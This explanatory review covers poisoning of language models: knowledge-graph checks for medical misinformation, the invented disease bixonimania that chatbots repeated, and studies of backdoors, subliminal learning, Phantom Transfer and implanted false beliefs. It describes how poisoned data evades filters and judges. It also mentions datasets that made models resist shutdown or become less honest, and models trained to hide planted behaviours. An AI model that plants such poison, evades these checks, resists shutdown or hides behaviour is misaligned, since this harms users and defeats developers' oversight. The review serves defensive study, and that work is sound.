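*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a later review, cites the experiment as evidence that benchmark scores can't be the main sign that a medical model is safe. It recommends testing models with deliberate misinformation and checking their output against biomedical knowledge bases. It also warns that for systems that retrieve documents, hidden instructions in a web page or clinical note are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

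### How the graph check works

The researchers' defence ignores the training data and examines what the model writes. It uses a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relations between them, and works roughly as follows:

1. Find the medical terms in the model's answer.
2. Turn each claim into two concepts and a relation between them. This is the same kind of triple that Google's Knowledge Vault collected.
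3. Look for that triple in the graph.
4. Flag the claim if it isn't there.

For example, "The MMR vaccine protects children against measles" becomes (MMR vaccine, prevents, measles). The graph contains this triple, so the claim passes. "The MMR vaccine causes autism" becomes (MMR vaccine, causes, autism). The graph contains both concepts but not this relation between them, so the check flags the claim.

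A doctor can see why each claim was flagged by checking which triple was missing from the graph. NYU Langone reports that the check screened answers almost in real time and can run on consumer hardware. It uses only the finished answer and doesn't need access to the model's parameters, so it could in principle catch a false claim from a retrieved page as well as one from training.

### What 91.9% and 85.7% mean

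Sensitivity is the share of harmful items that a check flags, which was 91.9% here. A check could reach 100% by flagging everything, so researchers also report precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

Alber and colleagues report an F1 of 85.7% and a sensitivity of 91.9%. Together, these imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm.

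In practice, a much larger share of the check's flags would probably be false alarms, because most answers from a medical chatbot are harmless. If half of the test material was harmful, the check caught 92 of every 100 harmful items and wrongly flagged about 23 of every 100 harmless ones. At those rates, if 1% of 10,000 answers were harmful, it would catch 92 of the 100 harmful answers but also flag over 2,200 harmless ones, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

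The false-positive rate would be lower if less of the test material were harmful. An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the material is harmful. If three-quarters of the items are harmful, a check that flags every item also gets an F1 of 85.7%.

A hospital could tolerate many false alarms if a flag only prompted the model to rewrite a sentence or cite a source. False alarms would be a bigger problem if a doctor had to read each flagged claim or if the system deleted it.

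### What a fixed reference can and cannot catch

The graph's main advantage is that its contents don't depend on how many pages make a claim. An attacker could publish 2,000 articles linking vaccines to autism, or two million under as many fake identities, and the triple would still be missing from the graph. Methods that cross-check sources without a trusted reference, such as the basic version of Knowledge-Based Trust, lack this protection.

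The price is that the check can judge only what fits into a triple and only what somebody has already recorded. Both limits lead to mistakes even when every entry in the graph is correct:

| What the model writes | Triple | Result | Is the result right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The MMR vaccine prevents measles | (MMR vaccine, prevents, measles) | Passes | Yes |
| The MMR vaccine causes autism | (MMR vaccine, causes, autism) | Flagged | Yes |
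| Take ten times the usual dose of metformin for your diabetes | (metformin, treats, diabetes) | Passes | No |
| Isotretinoin will clear up your acne, written to a pregnant patient | (isotretinoin, treats, acne) | Passes | No |
| A drug approved last week treats a rare cancer | (new drug, treats, rare cancer) | Flagged | No |

The third and fourth answers are the most worrying because they could seriously hurt someone. Isotretinoin does treat acne, but it can cause severe birth defects. A graph could also store doses and warnings, but the software would have to extract those details correctly from free text and would need data showing that the patient is pregnant. An answer that is dangerous because it leaves out a warning is even harder to catch, since it contains no false claim to look up.

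An attacker who knew about the check could exploit these gaps by writing articles that name the correct drugs but give the wrong doses. The 91.9% rate is for models poisoned with ordinary misinformation, so it is probably too optimistic for an attack designed to evade the graph.

The last row is a problem of coverage, because a missing triple is weaker evidence against a claim when the graph is less complete. Google's reference, Freebase, lacked a birthplace for most of the people in it, so a missing birthplace gave little reason to doubt a claim about where someone was born. Medical graphs have gaps too, and are likely to lack the newest treatments. They can also include treatments that better evidence has since overturned, because the medical literature still contains them.

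Later work confirms that the quality of the graph is critical. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses* (2025) tested a graph-based method called FAITH, whose scores matched clinicians' judgements significantly better than other automatic methods' scores did. FAITH also identifies which claim in an answer is doubtful. But the researchers warn that it needs a graph with high coverage and precision to be reliable, and they hope newer medical graphs will provide this.

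*MedRAGChecker* (2026) splits an answer into claims and gives each a confidence score, based partly on whether the retrieved text supports the claim and partly on a graph of drugs and diseases. A true finding that the graph lacks can therefore still get some credit if a retrieved paper supports it. This compromise seems sensible, but it leaves the check partly vulnerable to poisoning, because a planted paper would support its own false claim. How much that matters depends on how much weight the text gets when the graph has no information about a claim.

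### An invented disease

Planted papers are a realistic threat in medicine. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. Her team published just two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online without peer review), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on Chris Stokel-Walker's reporting in Nature.

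The preprints contained many clues that they were fake. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "the Lying Loser" and that his university and its city don't exist. The text said the entire paper was made up, including its 50 patients. It also thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and acknowledged funding from the Sideshow Bob Foundation.

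Chatbots repeated the claim anyway. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said blue light caused it. Another AI tool said one in 90,000 people had it, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*.

The chatbots gave some of these answers when asked about bixonimania by name. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, they first suggested real conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of screens.

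She designed the hoax to show students where training data comes from, and attributes the result to Common Crawl. Live search better explains the earliest answers, because the first preprint appeared on 26 April 2024 and no chatbot could have trained on it and reached the public within days. Nobody else had heard of the name, so a search for it would have found little besides the hoax.

The academic format probably also helped. Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real* cites Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School, who says studies have found that AI systems are more likely to elaborate on false information when it looks like formal medical writing.

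### From preprint to journal

In November 2024, the hoax reached a peer-reviewed journal, Cureus. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark circles around the eyes. In their discussion, they call bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and add that research on the mechanism is under way.

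That sentence's only source was the hoax, so it repeated the claim without adding evidence. But it appeared in a study of real patients that also found a link between screen time and the severity of dark circles. Patients with mild dark circles averaged 3.1 hours of screen time, and those with severe ones averaged 6.6 hours. Only 11 patients had severe dark circles, and people who spend longer on screens may differ in other ways, such as how much they sleep. Even a well-established link would not show that a separate disease exists. Still, a careless reader or a program summarising the paper could easily take the figures as support for bixonimania.

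Osmanovic Thunström says the journal citation made the chatbots treat the disease as more credible. She doesn't give before-and-after figures, but her account is plausible because a peer-reviewed paper is the kind of second source a careful system would look for.

A knowledge graph built before 2024 would not have contained bixonimania, so software checking claims against it could have flagged the made-up word, but only if it recognised the word as a medical term. If the software matched words against a list of known diseases, it might have skipped the claim instead.

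The greater danger comes from updating the graph. Keeping a medical graph current means adding relations from new publications, which human curators or software have to read. A program that processed the Cureus paper could have extracted (bixonimania, is a form of, periorbital melanosis) and (blue light, causes, bixonimania). After that, the check would pass the false claims it had previously flagged. Accurate web pages would not correct the error, however many there were, because the check doesn't depend on the number of pages, which is also why flooding the web with false ones doesn't affect it. This update is hypothetical, but the hoax had already fooled some readers, and it would have required only one more curator or program to accept the claims without verifying them.

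Updating the graph more slowly would reduce this risk, but the delay would have to be long. The Cureus paper stood for 16 months before the journal retracted it in March 2026. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) on 10 April 2026, almost two years after posting it and three days after Nature's report. With a two-year delay, the check would flag every treatment introduced in the meantime. It might be better to require independent studies for each new disease, and to record which paper each triple came from so that a retraction also removes the triple. Both measures depend, as peer review does, on someone examining the sources properly.

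There are signs that they often don't. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier audit of open-access biomedical papers that flagged thousands of references to papers that seem not to exist. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Many fabricated references come with an identifier that leads to an unrelated paper, so software could catch them by comparing titles. That check would not have caught references to the bixonimania preprints, because those preprints existed at the address given.

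### Did the chatbots improve?

After bixonimania was exposed as fake, Straight Arrow News retested Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT. None of them suggested it as a diagnosis for dark circles or sore eyes, and all three said it wasn't a real disease when asked about it directly. Google told reporters that the earlier answers came from older models, and OpenAI said that its current models give safer and more accurate health information.

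Both may be true, but this test can't confirm it. By then, news articles about the hoax were easy to find, so even a chatbot that repeats whatever it finds could have given the correction. A fair test needs a fake disease that nobody has exposed.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) uses a similar setup, in which one model plays a doctor and another plays a patient who insists over several turns on having a particular condition but reports no new symptoms. In some versions the condition is invented, such as "Avernex syndrome". Another patient voices mild doubt without naming a disease, which shows how much the doctor model changes its answer simply because it was contradicted. The setup includes no planted documents, so a model that accepts Avernex syndrome is deferring to the patient rather than repeating poisoned data. The same comparison would have been useful for bixonimania, where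 some chatbots may just have elaborated on a word the user supplied.

### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. It names data poisoning and requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data or the pretrained components they build on. For systems that keep learning after release, providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

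The article doesn't prescribe a method or set a maximum attack success rate. A provider could use a knowledge-graph check to help meet the requirement, but Alber and colleagues' results suggest that good scores on the usual medical benchmarks would be poor evidence of compliance.

As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply these duties from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Software sold for diagnosis will often count as high-risk because it is a medical device. A general chatbot that answers a question about sore eyes probably won't, so the duties may not cover the kind of system that treated bixonimania as real.

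## Harmless-looking training data that changes a model

Fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this with harmless facts in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). Alex Cloud and colleagues showed it with text written by another model, including lists of numbers, in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), a later version of which appeared in Nature in 2026. Checking a dataset against a knowledge graph would not reveal the problem if every claim in it is true, or if it contains only numbers and so has no claims to look up.

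### Harmless facts about one man

Betley and colleagues wrote 90 questions and answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, on subjects such as his birthplace and taste in music. None of them identifies him on its own, but a model fine-tuned on all 90 took on his persona, including when asked about other subjects.

Berczi, Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 (*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*). They asked the model for its name, its parents' names, and when and where it was born. It answered as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes through the 90 facts, and 99% of the time after five.

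Putting the facts in the prompt, without any training, had a similar effect. About ten facts were enough to make Llama 3.3 70B identify as Hitler. On five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, its score for acceptable values fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell from about 91 to 74.

Berczi and colleagues explain this with the same arithmetic that makes independent reports strong evidence. Each fact fits many people but fits Hitler slightly better than most, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of his persona. A checker that looks at the facts one at a time misses their combined effect.

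The data doesn't have to describe a person. In another of Betley and colleagues' experiments, the training data only paired numbers with cities, such as 91 with Danzig, the German name for Gdańsk. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) replicated this experiment on the model Qwen3-14B. The trained model's outputs began to include unprompted German nationalism and Nazi-era history.

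Betley and colleagues also introduced inductive backdoors, in which a model infers both the trigger and the hidden behaviour. They trained a model on the Terminator's benevolent goals from the second film, where he protects people. When told that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, the model instead adopted the goals he has there as a killer. Berczi and colleagues put the same dataset in prompts, and GPT-4.1 gave evil answers about 70% to 79% of the time when the year was 1984. When the year was 1995, the setting of the second film, the rate was 2% to 8% across the two models they tested.

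A scanner that looks for memorised triggers, like Microsoft's, would find nothing here, because the training data contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

Subliminal learning involves two models, a teacher that writes training data and a student that learns from it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual set-up. Researchers tell the teacher to be obsessed with some animal, then have it continue sequences of numbers. They remove anything that mentions the animal and fine-tune the student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the teacher's.

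*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that student models chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before when their teacher model preferred owls. Cloud and colleagues also found that a broadly misaligned teacher, which gives harmful or hostile answers on many subjects, could pass on its misalignment through numbers. Filtering out numbers with bad associations did not prevent this.

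Gisler and colleagues tested whether a teacher model can pass a preference to a student model through ordinary sentences whose meaning is fixed. The teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrased sentences, and a second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Paraphrases by a teacher with a preference for dolphins raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 points when the sentences had nothing to do with animals and by 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was weaker for eagles (11 and 13 points) and small or absent for three other animals.

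The dolphin result is bad news for cross-checking, because the training text itself contradicted the preference and the student acquired it anyway.

In some models, much of the signal is a property of the whole dataset and can't be found by inspecting any single line. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced every number the teacher had written with one drawn at random, matching only how often the teacher began with each number. The small student model Pythia-160M still acquired 40% to 92% of the original preference. Models in the OLMo family acquired only 5% to 36%, and earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

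### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation that depends on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. A simple version goes like this. Suppose the teacher's parameters have moved a small distance d from that starting point. On any input, its output differs from the starting model's by about Jd, where J records how the output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small training step, of size η, to reduce its squared difference from the teacher's output, its parameters change by

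student's change = η × JᵀJd

The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change d is η × |Jd|², which can't be negative. So copying the teacher's outputs on any subject moves the student at least partly in the direction the teacher moved, unless the teacher's change didn't affect those outputs. A student with different starting parameters also differs from the teacher in many other ways, and a training step mostly reduces those differences.

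This explains why the content of the data can be irrelevant, but it covers only small changes and doesn't predict how large the effect will be. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher that was only given an instruction in its prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that such an instruction shifts the teacher's internal state in a certain direction and that the student learns the same shift. Part of that direction is specific to the model, which would explain why the effect transfers less strongly to other models.

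Cloud and colleagues found little or no transfer between different base models, but later work shows that a shared starting point isn't necessary, though it helps a great deal. Tang and colleagues varied the starting parameters, the order of the training data, the corpus, the size and the architecture, and found some transfer in every case. When the teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than any control, by a median of 35 points. When both the starting parameters and the data order differed, only 19% did, by a median of 0.8 points. They also found transfer when training updated all of a model's parameters, which counts against the claim that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters.

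Two other studies also found that traits pass poorly between model families through numbers or unrelated answers. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats led another copy of that model to name cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, but a Llama model did so in only a few percent. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that skill at counting letters could pass between copies of one model through unrelated text, but a student model from a different family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

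Hidden preferences pass between model families more easily when the training data is ordinary language. In Phantom Transfer, Draganov and colleagues used a Gemma model to write short answers to everyday requests that hid a fondness for a subject. Llama and Qwen students trained on these answers named Ronald Reagan as their favourite 74% and 96% of the time, but never did so after training on clean data. The researchers suggest that models share associations between subjects and styles of writing. Some are easy to see, as in the dataset favouring the United Kingdom, where a list of things people forget for a party included "bin liners", which a paraphrasing model changed to "trash bags". The mechanism may therefore differ from the one in Cloud and colleagues' theory.

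### How eleven defences did against Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues tested eleven ways of cleaning the data, including a control that removed a random 10%. Some defences had help that no real defender would get, such as an AI judge that was told exactly how the attack worked and which subject it promoted. The table gives the share of 50 questions on which GPT-4.1 mini named the promoted subject as its favourite after training on the cleaned data.

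| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word-frequency filter | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word-frequency filter with a clean copy to compare | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| AI judge looking for anything suspicious | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| AI judge told about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
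| Four statistical filters on text embeddings | 50–72% | 64–82% | 49–76% | 30–36% |
| Classifier trained on samples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

With only 50 questions, differences of about ten points could be chance. The word-frequency filters and AI judges clearly failed, since none flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same as their false-positive rates on clean data. Draganov and colleagues call the benefit of paraphrasing marginal, which seems too harsh because it cut the rate by at least half for three of the four subjects. It helped less with the larger GPT-4.1, though, and the remaining rate was still far above the near-zero rate after clean training.

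The poisoned data was also unusually concentrated, since every example in these datasets came from the biased teacher. This could realistically happen to a developer who buys or generates a whole dataset from one model, but it is less realistic for an attacker who can slip in only a few documents, and the attack's effect depends on the share of poisoned data.

The informed judge did much better on Betley and colleagues' data. It removed all of the Hitler facts and all of the examples about Israeli dishes, with almost no false positives. Those facts are individually harmless, but they have a subject that a reader who knows what to look for can recognise. The researchers don't report whether a judge without that knowledge would have noticed it.

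Changing the training method may work better than cleaning the data. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that student models often acquired the trait even when their training data was paraphrased. Freezing some of a model's layers helped only partly and made the model worse at learning the intended task. A modified training procedure called liminal training suppressed the trait while preserving much of the improvement in mathematics.

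### Testing a dataset by its effect

To check whether a statement is true, one needs the statement and a reference. Checking what training on a set of statements does is a different kind of measurement:

effect = rate of a behaviour after training the model on the dataset − rate before

The result depends on the whole dataset, the model, and which behaviour the tester thinks to measure. The direct way to find it is to train a model on the data and test it.

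In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary-looking datasets that cause unwanted behaviour and collected 6,575 of them, each with about 150 questions and answers. One consists mostly of everyday requests, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated, distressed apologies. Such effects don't require an attacker. Ye and colleagues cite business-skills training data that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, a problem the company discovered only after release.

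Reading the data was a poor substitute for training a model on it and testing the result. In 63% of cases, machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets named a behaviour that the data caused, when guessing would have scored 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, but this overstates its ability, because it often answered that the data made models resist being shut down, which was true of two-thirds of these datasets. When the only correct answer was the behaviour that the search had aimed for, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57% and the researchers 21%, against 12.5% for guessing.

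A trial run on a small model takes little compute, and the results often carry over to other models. Ye and colleagues found their datasets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 72% of them had the same effect on all five other models tested. For the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict, the figure was 53%. All these datasets had already affected the small model, so the percentages don't show how often a trial on a small model would miss an effect on other models. Draganov and colleagues' attack worked for more subjects on a 27-billion-parameter model than on smaller ones, and training on numbers generated by a teacher model mostly affects students that share its base model. A trial should therefore use the model the developer intends to train, or a close relative.

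Putting the data in a prompt would take even less compute, but it would miss a lot of the data that changes a model in training. Berczi and colleagues found that the German cities and Israeli dishes had essentially no effect in a prompt, even with 90 examples.

Researchers may be able to predict how far a known problem will spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on bad advice in one field and measured bad advice in others. The rates inside and outside the training field followed a similar curve in every model, so a curve fitted to four of them predicted the fifth fairly well. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) predicted the spread before training, using the similarity between the base model's internal activity on the training data and on the test questions. Both studies used openly harmful data, which a filter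 might catch anyway.

Knowing which behaviour to test for is harder. When Draganov and colleagues asked models directly about their favourite things, an AI judge flagged something odd in every evaluation of the pro-Reagan models, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean one. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished the pro-Reagan models from the clean one. Direct questions and prompts that began an answer for the model to finish both worked much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Fine-tuning on almost any data also shifts some behaviours, so a trial needs a control model trained on comparable clean data to avoid failing many harmless datasets.

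Inspecting a model's internals could reveal a change that nobody thought to test for. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, identified the hidden preference of nearly every student from its parameters alone. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) instead searches for the instructions that would have made the original model most likely to write the dataset, and an auditor can read those instructions. These results are promising, but they mostly involve simple traits that nobody had tried to conceal. *AuditBench* (2026) notes that the way researchers plant a behaviour can make it much easier to find, and trains some of its test models not to reveal their planted behaviours.

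Once a trial has revealed a trait, a developer may want to remove only the training examples that caused it. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried to trace animal preferences to individual number sequences. This worked well for dogs and poorly for elephants in one Qwen model, and it hardly worked at all in an OLMo model. Masking single tokens worked better than dropping whole sequences. The most reliable method compared the teacher with similar teachers that preferred other animals, but a defender would rarely have those other teachers.

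Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced the data and testing that model directly. This would catch a teacher whose parameters have changed, but their own teacher was an unmodified GPT-4.1 nano with one extra instruction. Testing it without that instruction would have found nothing wrong, so the record has to include the prompts too, and a malicious supplier could leave them out. Tang and colleagues add that teachers with equally strong preferences can pass them on to very different degrees.

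One defence also uses cross-checking, but between trained models instead of documents. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method by Narang and colleagues for cases where several datasets teach the same task and only a minority carry a hidden trait. Consensus between models trained on the different datasets keeps the trait out of the answers, although the affected models still have it. The developer doesn't need to know what the trait is, but most of the datasets must be clean, as with the passages in RobustRAG's vote.

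## Implanted false beliefs: whether a model can correct itself

If a developer can't find the poison in a dataset, the trained model might still be able to correct it, because a false fact ought to conflict with some of the many other facts the model has learned. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this by teaching models false facts and then giving them many chances to reject them. The models mostly kept the plausible falsehoods, but were less consistent about those that contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

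### How to implant a false fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning starts with a few paragraphs describing a world in which a false claim is true, including the claim's background and consequences. A language model then writes thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages, and researchers train the target model on them. Safety researchers use the method for benign purposes, such as making a model believe that nobody is testing it, but it is also a nearly ideal poisoning attack.

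Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 documents asserting it and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The documents for one fact cost about $80 to generate. A belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, many more than the 250 that planted a gibberish backdoor. Half of the training documents were false, a share an outside attacker could hardly achieve in a pretraining corpus. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens once a model holds a false belief than of how easily someone could implant one.

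"Belief" here means that a model answers and acts as if the fact were true. The facts fell into four groups:

| Kind of false fact | Example | When challenged | Strictest test of internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | Missed all of them |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly held | Missed three of five |
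| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Detected them |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile | Detected them |

The first group is the least informative because the true events were often surprising and the model already tended to favour the false version before training.

### Challenges and longer thinking

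One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers tested for this belief indirectly, for example by asking the model to write software for a smart oven or to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models trained on the documents generally used the false facts in tasks like these.

The trained models also held on to their false beliefs under pressure. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered its belief only slightly. In another, Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns pointing out contradictions, and the trained models often argued back with details from the invented world. Models that had only received the false fact in their prompt gave it up much more readily, so the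 tests could be used to distinguish firm beliefs from shallow ones.

The gravity example shows a partial failure. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but called the law false when asked to critique a text that stated it. It still had the right knowledge, but whether it used that knowledge depended on the question. A developer who tried only one kind of question could easily misjudge what such a model believes.

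Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason step by step, and had it write up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning while looking for contradictions. It switched between the true and false claims in 10% of cases or fewer. In one case, it wrote that 350°F was common advice but still answered 450°F. When it switched, it usually moved towards the truth if the false claim was obviously wrong, but towards the false claim if it was more plausible.

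The best models of late 2026 are much more capable and can reason for far longer, so they may do better. But capability alone did not help in these tests. Larger models in several families held the false beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones, probably because they learn more from the same documents.

### Consistent documents and credible ones

Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents to find out what made them effective. Removing contradictions with the invented world and stating its claims more directly made the documents much more effective. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests. Attributing the claims to well-known institutions, fictional ones or nobody in particular made no difference. Models that prefer a government agency to a social media user when both appear in the prompt may therefore show no such preference during training.

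The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice reduced belief only in the obvious errors, even though the model easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them. The bixonimania preprints also contained statements that they were made up, but this result suggests such statements may not protect a model that trains on them.

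Outside evidence weakened the implanted beliefs much more than reflection did. Belief fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But false search results pushed an unmodified model toward false beliefs by about as much. A model that readily accepts search results can therefore recover from bad training data, but it can also be misled by a planted page.

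### Looking inside the model

A model might say one thing and internally represent another. Researchers check for this by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. But the probe gave similar results when the false fact was only in the prompt, so it is a poor measure of how firmly a model holds a belief.

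The stricter test in the table used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted together. The researchers trained probes to separate true from false using all but one of the facts, then tested them on the one left out. A developer looking for unknown poison would not have these labelled examples. Even the successful detections may not mean that the model represented the claims as false, because the probes relied partly on how unusual the claims seemed.

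Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in a model's middle layers while it processed a claim, a method that needs no labelled facts. A model trained on one false fact still showed this signal for other false facts, but not for the one it had learned. An alarm based on the signal would generally work but would miss the poisoned fact.

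The absence of such a warning signal doesn't prove that a belief is firm either. Sutradhar and Roger also trained a model to accept any fact placed in a special part of its prompt. This model also lacked the signal, yet it gave up its beliefs when challenged more often than models trained on each fact separately.

Implanting beliefs can also make a model worse at separating fiction from reality. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on documents describing odd behaviours in AI systems. Afterwards, the model gave a 53% probability that the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, was real, up from 3%. For Harry Potter, the probability rose from 1% to 55%. An auditor could look for this damage by asking about fictional things unrelated to the suspected poison.

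The damage was smaller when the researchers trained a version of the model from before its chat training, then added the changes to the finished model. The figures were then 18% for the Tyrell Corporation and 25% for Harry Potter. Poison in a pretraining corpus also enters before chat training, so it would probably leave a fainter trace than training a finished model directly, as these experiments did.

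### Sudden flips

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, followed false beliefs as they formed. They continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on statements about 52 facts. Each fact had a correct answer and a plausible false one, such as "cheetah" and "tiger" for the fastest animal. The statements imitated news, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and other kinds of text. The researchers measured a model's belief by comparing the probabilities it gave the two answers:

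belief score = ln(probability of the correct answer) − ln(probability of the false answer)

If a model gives "cheetah" a probability of 0.6 and "tiger" 0.2, the score is about 1.1. If training reverses those probabilities, the score becomes about −1.1. A positive score means that the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one, and a negative score means the reverse.

The share of false statements mattered, unlike with a backdoor. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, the rate was 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55% in every model.

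The share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25% to 35%. As training continued, the models mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones and did not become noticeably less certain. This hinders self-correction because a system that looks things up only when unsure would have no extra reason to check.

Preferences also shifted suddenly after staying stable for long stretches. When every statement was false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps, or at most about a million tokens. Some of the suddenness may come from the measure, since the preferred answer flips when the score crosses zero, even if the score changes smoothly. Tracking the score itself would let developers see any earlier drift that right and wrong answers alone would miss.

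Beliefs about common, concrete facts shifted more than beliefs about specialised or time-specific ones. This is surprising, because a model has presumably seen the common facts more often. It also seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that falsehoods were easier to implant when the model already considered them fairly likely. One possible explanation is that a familiar fact can still have few connections to other facts. Calling a hockey puck a ball contradicts little else, whereas an inverse cube law of gravity contradicts much of physics. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the test also included the capital of France, which is connected to many other facts.

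Asking a model to defend its answer did not help. Early in training, the models gave coherent reasons for false answers, for instance justifying an atomic number of 4 for helium by claiming that it has four protons. Later, they often produced fragments or repeated themselves. Their scores on a test of commonsense reasoning also fell sharply, so the later results may partly reflect general damage from training on such a narrow set of statements.

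Churina and colleagues restored some correct answers by copying internal activity from an unpoisoned version of the model into the poisoned one. This worked in up to 56.8% of cases, but less well on strongly held false beliefs. It also requires a clean copy, and a developer who knew which copy was clean could use that one instead.

### When models can correct their answers

Research on self-correction mostly concerns mistakes in answering a question, not beliefs acquired in training. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that without outside feedback, models struggled to fix their reasoning and sometimes did worse after trying. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) describes this result as a drop in performance on every benchmark tested.

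Reviewing its own answers can lower a model's accuracy, because the model may change correct answers to wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and its review fixes a fifth of the wrong answers but changes a tenth of the right ones to wrong. It gains four correct answers and loses eight, so its score falls to 76. The more accurate a model already is, the better its review has to be at leaving correct answers alone.

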